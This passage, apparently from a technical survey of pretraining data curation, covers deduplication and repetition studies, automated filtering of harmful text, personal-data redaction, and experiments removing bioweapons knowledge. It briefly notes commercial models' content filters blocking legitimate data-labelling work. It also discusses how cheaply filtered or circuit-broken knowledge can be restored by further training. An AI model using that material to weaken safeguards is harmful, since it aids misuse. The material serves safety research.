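The one-third figure is a rough estimate, because each setting had a single training run and the curve is based on only six runs. The trend across model sizes is also hard to extend. The fitted formula for the most harmful number of repeats is 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96), where N is the number of parameters. It gives about 8 for a model with 7 billion parameters and less than 1 for a model with 70 billion, which is impossible. According to the paper's abstract, the most harmful amount of repeated data grows faster than computing power, but the fitted exponent of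 0.93 means it grows slightly slower.

### Several passes over selected text

Developers also repeat text on purpose when they train for more than one epoch, or complete pass through the corpus. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a whole corpus are nearly as good as new text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues asked whether repeating good text is better than adding worse text.

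The experiments used two open web corpora, RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline. DCLM-baseline contains the 10% of RefinedWeb documents that a quality classifier scored highest. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters. Each trained on 252 billion tokens, either in a single pass over DCLM-baseline text or in repeated passes over a smaller amount of it. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks.

| Passes | Distinct tokens | Standard weight decay | Best weight decay |
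|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Weight decay pulls the model's weights towards zero during training, which helps keep it from fitting individual texts too closely. Doubling it recovered more than half of the performance lost by making ten passes. With that change, ten passes over the filtered text beat one pass over the same number of tokens from RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues warn that this would probably stop being true if data became much scarcer than computing power. A couple of passes over the larger pool would then be better.

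These results are compatible with the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues found. In both studies, repeated text did worse than new text of the same quality, and the ten passes outperformed only lower-quality text. The kind of repetition also differed. Ten even passes leave each document's share of the training data unchanged, whereas in the worst case for the 344-million-parameter model, less than 0.1% of the distinct text took up 10% of training, more than a hundred times its natural share.

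Repeating all the data equally still increases memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues compared different stages of a small model's training and found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled its copying, whether a string had few copies or many. If that trend continued, ten passes would lead to nearly 40 times as much copying as one. This increase would not show up in an average over 22 tasks.

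### The case for keeping some copies

Text that many sites have copied may be spam or a legal notice, but it may also be something people found worth copying. Fang and colleagues tested this by cutting DCLM-baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in several ways and training a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

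| How they chose the text | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each cluster whole, with all its copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Reduce every cluster to one copy, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random, ignoring duplication | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document with at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of documents that rank high on both quality score and copy count | 46.1 | 46.0 |

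The first row shows the harm from uneven repetition, since the surviving documents kept all their copies. The second and third rows give a reason not to remove every duplicate. Random selection keeps about 3.6% of the corpus, so a document with one copy has a 3.6% chance of being kept, while a document with seven copies has a 23% chance of keeping at least one. The resulting sample contains few repeats but favours widely copied documents, and it did better than a sample that gave every document an equal chance.

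The size of this advantage depends on the deduplication software. Another group's deduplicated version of the same corpus scored 43.6 on the 22 tasks, which leaves a gap of only 0.8, although the gap on MMLU stayed large. With a model of about 12 billion parameters, the original led 55.0 to 53.3 after one pass, but the deduplicated version led by half a point after ten. DCLM-baseline had also already passed a strict quality filter. In an unfiltered crawl, many of the most copied pages would be advertising and templates, so a high copy count would be a much weaker sign of quality.

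FineWeb, the web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, was deduplicated in separate parts. According to Fang and colleagues, its developers had observed that deduplicating the whole corpus together did not always improve the model. Deduplicating in parts leaves widely copied pages with some extra weight, but how much depends on chance, as it does with sharded suffix arrays.

*K2-V2* describes a way to get the same benefit with more control. Its developers first removed duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and their curated sources, so that any repetition would be "a design choice, not an accident". They then repeated web documents according to how many copies they had found:

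| Copies found | Weight in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The reasoning is that a page that stays on the web for years is probably worth keeping. About 65% of the English web text in the final mixture comes from documents with more than one copy. The scale limits the weight of heavily copied pages, so a page with 5,000 copies counts only ten times.

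Giving the highest weight to clusters of 1,000 or more documents is hard to justify, since the developers' own analysis found that these usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar templates. This has very little practical effect because such documents make up less than 0.01% of the mixture. The developers chose the weights by judgement, with some guidance from small experiments, so another corpus may need different ones.

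Deliberate repetition helps mainly when good text is scarce. When Fang and colleagues selected 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, allowing up to four copies of the best documents didn't help. The model scored 46.0, against 46.1 with one copy of each document. They then selected the same number of tokens from a pool of only 280 billion that was full of duplicates. This time the model scored 41.2 with up to five copies of the best documents, against 40.4 when each selected document was used about three times.

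### Translations and larger models

All these policies identify copies by their wording. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a capable model may also treat two differently worded texts as copies if they mean the same thing. They made altered versions of 1,000 documents by translating them into Chinese, French and German and by introducing small errors such as missing words. For each version they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the model's weights.

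In small models, a document and its translation often updated the weights in directions no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models the directions were clearly more similar, so a translation teaches a strong model some of the same things again. The experiment did not include paraphrases, but the same argument would apply to them.

Kazdan and colleagues express the effect as a reduced number of useful documents:

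n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similarly the model responds to two versions of the same meaning, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, 10 million documents with a million distinct meanings are worth about 5 million independent documents. If ρ is 0.5, as it might be for a stronger model, the same documents are worth about 1.7 million.

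Larger corpora also contain more texts with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, the distance shrank at a steady rate as the sample grew. Beyond 10 million it shrank much faster. In a corpus of text written by language models, the distance began to shrink faster at about a tenth of that size.

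Translations are less certain to harm training than exact copies. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise translations, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they call a worst case. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so smaller pools meant more repeats. Using a small pool barely hurt the smallest models, but it hurt larger ones increasingly, up to the largest at 344 million parameters. Translations may do less damage than exact repeats, since they also teach the model another language. The case for removing them is therefore much weaker than the case for removing exact copies.

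### What to measure before choosing

A developer needs to know how many training tokens come from documents with two copies, with ten and with several hundred. The overall share of duplicates is not enough, because Chudnovsky and colleagues held it at 10% and still saw the damage vary widely. The count should cover the full corpus, since a sample will miss most of the repetition. Fang and colleagues found 33% near-duplicates in a version of DCLM-baseline built from a small set of crawl files, and 83% in one built from 20 times as many.

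Someone should then read documents from clusters of different sizes. If the large clusters are mostly licences and shop templates, copy count is a poor guide to quality, and one copy of each document is enough. If they are mostly reference pages and well-known articles, that is a reason to give them more weight, up to a fixed limit.

The next step is to divide the training budget by the number of distinct tokens left after filtering, which gives the number of passes over the data. A developer with 400 billion good tokens and a budget of 2 trillion would need five passes, and should compare that with a looser filter that needs only one or two. The test models for this comparison must be trained on equal numbers of tokens, with weight decay adjusted for each policy. They must also come in more than one size, because in experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, a shortage of distinct text that hurt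 the larger models had little effect on the smallest ones.

The held-out text used to score these models must not have copies in the training data. Lee and colleagues tested an existing model, Transformer-XL, on a standard set of news sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.1 on sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on the rest. A test set with many near-duplicates of training sentences would favour the policy whose model memorises the most.

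Memorisation needs a separate test. The developer can prompt each test model with the openings of training documents, grouped by how many copies of each the raw corpus contained, and count how often the model continues them word for word. Grouping by the original count also reveals texts that deduplication missed, because the model will still reproduce them far more often than the others.

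## How unwanted text is identified automatically

Software can find duplicates without anyone judging what a page contains, but before it can remove harmful text, the developer has to decide what counts as harmful and write that down. The tools for applying that decision range from a list of banned web addresses to a large language model that checks each page against written instructions. Tools that need little computation make crude mistakes, and the better ones need too much to run on every page, so developers often combine them.

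### Writing the removal policy

A removal policy lists the categories of text to take out, typically weapons instructions, explicit sexual content, self-harm instructions, hate speech and personal data. Developers rarely publish these policies in detail. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filtering for harm. In its report on the Gemma models, Google said only that it used heuristics and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content".

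The available tools also limit what developers remove. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), pretraining filters most often target hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual content. Developers who want to remove other material may need a new classifier. For example, Chen, Tucker and colleagues used one at Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025).

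Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, wrote one of the more detailed public rubrics, which runs to 8,000 words, for a family of small models that label training documents. It grades safety on five levels: safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful and illegal. Labellers must consider the context, intent and likely audience, so a historical discussion of a sensitive subject is only a mild concern, while a guide to a dangerous activity is harmful. But the rubric lists graphic medical descriptions alongside pornography as examples of "not safe for work", so a developer who deleted everything at that level or worse could lose surgical textbooks.

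Narrow categories are easier to apply than broad ones. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that language models labelled documents inconsistently when asked about overall quality, because "quality" is ambiguous. The models were instead asked separately about educational value, scientific content and toxicity.

### Separating a topic from a harmful treatment of it

Pages that offer suicide prevention advice and pages that encourage suicide usually share many words. The taxonomy in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) is based on the difference between such pages. For each of five kinds of harm, a page is safe if it is unrelated to the harm, topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or constructively, and toxic if it promotes the harm or helps someone do it. For example, an article on why some people believe the earth is flat is topical,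 while a page spreading health disinformation is toxic.

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft wrote a prompt that applies this taxonomy and ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a million English pages from each of three sources. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic pages, then the percentage of topical ones.

| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.5 |
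| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 1.6 / 1.3 |
| Any of these | 4.1 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 10.6 |

The filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb contain much less toxic sexual content than raw Common Crawl, but most other kinds of toxic content are about as common in them as in the raw crawl, or more common. One reason is that quality filters remove shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of pages on news, health and social topics. In FineWeb, pages that discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic outnumber toxic pages by almost three to one, so a filter that removed every page on these subjects would delete mostly legitimate text.

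These percentages include the prompt's own mistakes. Two experts labelled 491 pages to measure those mistakes. Mendu and colleagues also used the prompt's labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, and tested it on other pages that the prompt had labelled. The scores give precision, then recall, for recognising toxic pages.

| Harm | Prompt, compared with experts | HarmFormer, compared with prompt |
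|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Any of these | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

HarmFormer's self-harm score measures only agreement with the prompt, so a far better score than the prompt's doesn't mean HarmFormer is more accurate. The experts' set contained 12 toxic self-harm pages, and the prompt's scores correspond to finding ten of them and wrongly flagging seven others. HarmFormer therefore learned from labels that may often be wrong, which also makes the 1.6% figure for FineWeb uncertain. That figure also depends on how the policy separates dieting from extreme dieting, because extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts together account for 91% of the toxic self-harm cases.

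Hate is difficult for a different reason. Many of the errors are on news pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

### Lists of web addresses

The test that needs the least computation checks only a page's address, so it can reject a page before its text is extracted. Several corpora use a list that schools use to block websites. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated crawlers contribute entries, and the maintainer updates the list two or three times a week.

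*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a version of a website blocklist with 4.6 million entries, nearly all of them for pornography and only 390 for hate and similar content. It matched 0.73% of a sample of 832 million pages. The developers then inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they had so many pages that they accounted for a significant part of the removals. Checking a random sample of entries would probably have missed these mistakes, so it is better to start with the entries that remove the most pages.

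For sites missing from the list, RefinedWeb's developers also searched the address for suspicious words. Some strings block a page wherever they appear, some only as whole words, and milder ones such as "webcam" only if at least two appear. Matching whole words avoids blocking every address that contains "massachusetts" because it includes the string "ass".

An address list that blocks a whole site removes its good pages along with the bad ones. It also misses harmful pages on sites that nobody has listed.

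### Word lists

Checking a document against a word list takes one quick lookup per word on an ordinary processor. The best-known list, used to filter the C4 dataset, is a public collection of obscene, mostly sexual words. The strictest rule removes any document that contains even one listed word.

*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, uses the German and English versions of the list but removes a document only if its share of listed words is too high. One obscene word is 5% of a 20-word comment but 0.05% of a 2,000-word chapter. The rule therefore keeps a novel with occasional swearing, but also a long document with one vile paragraph.

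Word lists don't account for how a word is used. They can flag an article on suicide prevention because it contains "self-harm", and they miss dangerous instructions written in ordinary vocabulary. A longer list catches more harmful text but also flags more medical text.

### Classifiers based on short word sequences

A simple trained classifier, such as the open-source program fastText, assigns a set of numbers to each word and short word sequence, averages them over the whole text, and converts the average into a probability for each category. Training on labelled examples adjusts the numbers. Scoring takes a few arithmetic operations per word and doesn't need a graphics processor. The typical mistake comes from the averaging, because a page that quotes a threat to condemn it can have nearly the same average as a page that makes the threat.

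*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, used two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual and other unsafe content. The developers trained them on a public set of labelled comments and deleted individual sentences instead of whole pages. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold removed only about five times as much text because most scores were close to 0 or 1.

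Small test models generally did better with the lower threshold, but the developers chose the higher one to keep enough text. The tests measured abilities such as common-sense reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that the extra sentences removed by the lower threshold were harmful. Scoring sentences separately also removes context, so the classifier gives a hateful quotation the same score whether it comes from a history book or an extremist's blog.

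*Beam Model Technical Report* compares Reflection's quality classifier with fastText, a simpler classifier trained on the same labels. fastText was less accurate, scoring 0.85 against 0.95 on ordinary web pages and 0.75 against 0.91 on hand-picked tricky documents. The labels concerned quality, so the gap may be different for harmful text.

### Small fine-tuned language models

A small language model can use word order and surrounding sentences to identify unwanted text. The developer takes a pretrained model and trains it further on labelled documents. HarmFormer, for instance, has 149 million parameters and was trained on 253,000 pages. At roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, processing a 1,024-token page takes about 300 billion operations. A graphics processor can do this in a fraction of a second, but the time adds up over billions of pages.

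The labelled examples can matter more than the choice of model. HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities that were banned for abuse, had a recall of 0.29 on Mendu and colleagues' test pages. Further training on their labelled pages raised its recall to 0.78. Switching to the model behind HarmFormer raised recall to 0.79, and doubling the amount of each page given to that model raised it to 0.81.

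A classifier also learns to miss the unwanted text that its labels miss. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a toxicity classifier that its developers trained on 320,000 labelled comments to match the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service. Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages among the experts' 491 because it concentrates on hate, sexual content and bias, and a classifier that matched its scores perfectly would miss the same pages.

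These models can process only a limited length of text at once. HarmFormer's limit is 1,024 tokens, so it will miss a harmful passage near the end of a long document unless the developer splits the document and scores each part.

### Large models prompted with the policy

The most expensive option is to have a large language model label each document according to the written policy. The developer doesn't need thousands of labelled examples and can change the policy by editing the prompt. A large model is also better at judging intent, although Mendu and colleagues' results on hate show that it still makes many mistakes.

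A prompt that works with one model may fail with another. Mendu and colleagues tuned their prompt for GPT-4o, with which it had a recall of 0.79 on the experts' pages. The same prompt had a recall of 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Developers therefore have to retest the prompt when they change models.

Long instructions also increase the computation needed for each label. Idahl and colleagues' full prompt takes about 14,000 tokens, far longer than most web pages. They trained smaller models to apply the same rubric with a prompt of about 800 tokens. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, labels 27 documents a second on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, labeling the 97 billion pages left after exact deduplication for Beam would take about a million processor-hours. That is roughly a quarter of the processor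 time spent on pretraining Beam, ignoring differences between processors. Idahl and colleagues tested their models against labels from Gemini 3 Pro, so their scores don't show how often people would agree with the models' labels.

Commercial models may also refuse to label some documents. Idahl and colleagues found that content filters sometimes blocked the labelling of problematic documents, and they labelled a small number by hand. A pipeline that keeps unlabelled documents could therefore let through some of the worst material.

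Cleaning a corpus allows more time per document than screening a live conversation, because no user is waiting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) suggests that a developer might use a 1-billion-parameter model for live screening and a 27-billion-parameter model for cleaning data.

### Why rare content is hard to filter

Precision falls when the unwanted material is rare, and most harmful categories are a tiny part of the web. Suppose 0.1% of a billion documents are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents:

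1. There are 1 million harmful documents, of which the classifier flags 950,000.
2. There are 999 million harmless documents, of which it flags 9.99 million.
3. It therefore flags 10.94 million documents in total.
4. Its precision is 0.95/10.94, or about 9%.

More than nine in ten of the flagged documents are harmless. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, using invented recall and false-alarm rates:

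| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful documents missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 49.95 million (5%) | 10,000 | 2% |
| Low | 95% | 9.99 million (1%) | 50,000 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 999,000 (0.1%) | 200,000 | 44% |
| Very high | 50% | 99,900 (0.01%) | 500,000 | 83% |

Moving from the low to the high threshold keeps about 9 million more harmless documents and lets through another 150,000 harmful ones, a ratio of 60 to 1. A developer could easily accept that for mild profanity, but for detailed weapons instructions might prefer to lose the harmless documents, especially if they are only 1% of the corpus. However, those losses are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a filter for weapons instructions could remove a large share of the corpus's microbiology.

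This problem may not show up in published scores. About a third of the pages in the experts' test set were toxic, compared with a few percent of the web, so the prompt's precision of 0.87 would probably be lower on a random crawl. The harmless pages in the test set were also harder than average, since many were topical, so a developer can't calculate the precision on a crawl exactly from the test set. To measure it, the developer has to have people read a random sample of what the filter flags in the actual corpus.

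### Combining cheap and expensive tests

A cascade runs a test that needs little computation on every document, then runs a better test on only the suspicious ones. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list to clear about 92% of documents and a small fine-tuned model to review the rest. This took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

In the billion-document example, the low threshold flags 10.94 million documents. Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model could review those in about 113 processor-hours, compared with 10,300 for the full billion. If the model labels as harmful 90% of the harmful documents it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade removes 855,000 harmful documents and about 200,000 harmless ones. Its precision is then 81% and its overall recall 85.5%, both higher than with the high threshold alone.

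The 2% figure may be too optimistic. The harmless documents that reach the review are ones the first classifier got wrong, so they are harder to classify than average. If the review wrongly confirmed 20% of them as harmful, precision would fall to 30%. The two tests should therefore be chosen to make different kinds of mistakes. Pairing HarmFormer with the prompt used to train it would help less than one would expect from their separate scores, because both are less accurate on news reports about hate.

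The review covers only the documents that the first test flags, so in this example it misses 50,000 harmful documents. The first test should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, and the developer should check a sample of the documents it clears as well as those it flags.

### Languages other than English

Many of these tools were built for English. Each language needs its own word list, and matching whole words works badly in languages that build long words from smaller parts. A German list will miss a compound that contains a listed obscene word unless the software also searches inside words, which creates new false alarms.

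Classifiers don't always work across languages either. FineWeb's educational-quality classifier, trained only on English, worked poorly when tried for the Portuguese corpus, so Portuguese classifiers were built instead, including one for offensive content. HarmFormer covers only English, and Mendu and colleagues say their taxonomy omits content that is offensive only in particular cultures.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, trained separate toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. Using a fixed percentage avoids the need to find comparable thresholds for all the classifiers, but it removes the same share of documents however many are toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four fifths of those removed are nontoxic, while if 8% are toxic, at least three eighths of the toxic documents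 remain.

Idahl and colleagues compared six European languages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, and found that the same pipeline produced quite different mixtures of text. They recommend setting thresholds separately for each language. That requires labelled test documents in every language, and these are scarcest for the languages with the weakest filters.

### Redacting personal data

Personal data often takes up only a few characters of a useful page, so a developer can replace a phone number with a marker and keep everything else. This would not work for weapons instructions, where the harmful information may be spread throughout the document.

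The usual tool is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the form of a piece of text. For an email address, the pattern might be some letters or digits, an @ sign and a domain name. *Apertus* used regular expressions to find and replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers. *Dolma* searched for email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers because patterns can find these with high precision, and a model-based detector would have been too slow for the whole corpus.

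If a web page contains five or fewer items of personal data, Dolma replaces each with a marker. If it contains more, Dolma deletes the page. Masking affected 0.02% of documents and deletion affected 0.001%. Dolma deletes Reddit posts with any personal data because the posts are so short. In Dolma's tests, the choice between masking and deletion had no effect on model performance, as expected with so few documents involved.

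Pattern matching identifies data by its form, regardless of whom it belongs to. Idahl and colleagues' rubric treats a researcher's university email address on a paper as harmless and a private person's address in a forum as personal data, but a regular expression for email addresses matches both. Pattern matching also misses a named person's medical history told in ordinary sentences. Even if software removes the name, details such as a village, a job and a rare illness may still identify the person.

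The forms of personal data also vary by country. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) covers about 336 types of personal data across 13 language regions, while Dolma's patterns look for three types. A pattern written for one country's identity numbers may miss another's, or match ordinary product codes.

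## Removing weapons knowledge and testing whether it worked

Developers filter weapons knowledge out of training data so that the model never learns it. A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it in response to a clever prompt, and someone who downloads the model can't uncover it by undoing its training to refuse requests. To test whether filtering works, researchers pretrain pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data included the removed text, and give both the same tests. In most of these experiments, the filtered models knew less about the removed subject and roughly as much about everything else. It is less clear how much protection this gives, because a filtered model can still be trained on the missing material later or be given it in a prompt.

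### Testing for ignorance

Most teams test for weapons knowledge with a substitute called WMDP, because publishing questions about how to make weapons would be risky. Subject experts wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge of the field, but doesn't directly measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

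Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three existing models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options, without the questions. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly this way, which left 868. Their own unfiltered model scored 53% on the full set but only 43% on the remaining questions. As a harder test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

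### A blocklist, with and without a second check

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built their filter for biological threats in three steps:

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects and proposed technical terms for a blocklist. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. Software flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million out of 410 million.
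3. A small fine-tuned model reviewed the flagged documents.

The "strong" filter skips the third step and deletes everything the blocklist flags. The "weak" filter does the same for most of pretraining and adds the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, which are higher-quality and more scientific text. In that text, the weak filter removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the blocklist alone.

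The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in two test sets, with a precision of 58% in one and 44% in the other. A published sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "memory b cells", all of which are common in ordinary medical writing. Precision on the web was probably much lower than in the tests. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the blocklist removed. If the classifier was roughly right, most of the 34.5 million deleted documents had little to do with biological threats. The researchers deliberately accepted over-filtering so that they would miss fewer relevant documents.

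Using both steps throughout would have added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. About half of that was for generating extra examples to train the classifier, an amount that wouldn't grow with the corpus. Running the classifier on the flagged documents accounted for only about 0.25%.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller corpora. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

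| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| General average | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. When they were shown, it beat chance by 10.4 points, compared with 18.0 for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed about 42% of the advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions.

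The weak filter suppressed about as much threat knowledge as the strong filter, and the model trained with it did better on the general tests. Deleting the extra biology from the final stage, as the strong filter did, therefore brought little benefit. Small differences between the filtered models may be due to chance, though, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

These tests probably overstate how well the filters work. The papers used to build the blocklist came from a collection that includes sources for the WMDP questions. A filter built this way should be especially good at removing the knowledge that WMDP tests, and might miss more of the weapons knowledge that it doesn't cover.

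O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on threat questions. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Further training and information in the prompt

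Anyone can continue training an open-weight model, so filtering its training data is useful only if the removed knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had generally failed within several hundred steps.

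One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training didn't bring back the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a retraining run of ten thousand steps costs about 50 dollars and that reversing the filter would cost less than 100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. Pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 processor-hours, compared with roughly ten for the retraining. Filtering is much more durable than the alternatives, but it wouldn't stop a competent attacker with a small budget.

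Filtering also didn't stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from answering from the abstract. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the relevant passage.

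### Six ways to find weapons text

Before removing weapons text at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared six methods of detecting it.

| Method | How it judges a document | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written policy | High |
| Prediction gap, fine-tuned | A model trained on harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
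| Prediction gap, prompted | The same comparison, using a model with harmful examples in its prompt | High |
| fastText | Words and word pairs resemble those in harmful examples | Very low |
| Name matching | Listed names of concern make up a large share of the text | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. They compared the methods by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

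Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan and tried adding either the prompted classifier or name matching. They then pretrained models on the filtered data. Adding name matching did not consistently help. When they added the prompted classifier, filtering slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it.

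Chen and colleagues suggest the test documents were the problem. These were a language model's answers to exam questions, which are short and clearly about one thing, while a real web page may mention a dangerous subject in passing or bury a useful detail in a long discussion. They also suspect that harm in real documents is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn unstated distinctions from examples. The 0.02 gap on synthetic documents was a poor basis for choosing a filter.

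The fine-tuned classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues report that it reduced performance on weapons questions by 33%, which they calculate after subtracting the 25% that guessing would get:

1. The unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above chance.
2. The filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above chance.
3. The filtered model kept 5.8/8.7, or 67%, of the advantage over guessing, so it lost 33%.

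The raw score fell by only 2.9 points. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 39%. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much filtering would remove from a model that could answer most of the questions.

At the chosen threshold, the filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or natural science. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed text. Chen and colleagues built both corpora with the same number of documents, so this loss came from what the filter removed, not from having less text.

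### Filtering single tokens

A filter that removes whole documents has to delete a long travel guide to remove one paragraph on treating malaria. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a filter could remove only the unwanted words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

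Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The hotel has a rooftop pool and keeps antivenom for snake bites," and the classifier marks the last five words as medical. The developer can either mask or replace those words. Masking leaves them in the model's input, but training doesn't adjust the model to predict them. Replacement substitutes a placeholder for each marked token. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something from the marked words. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

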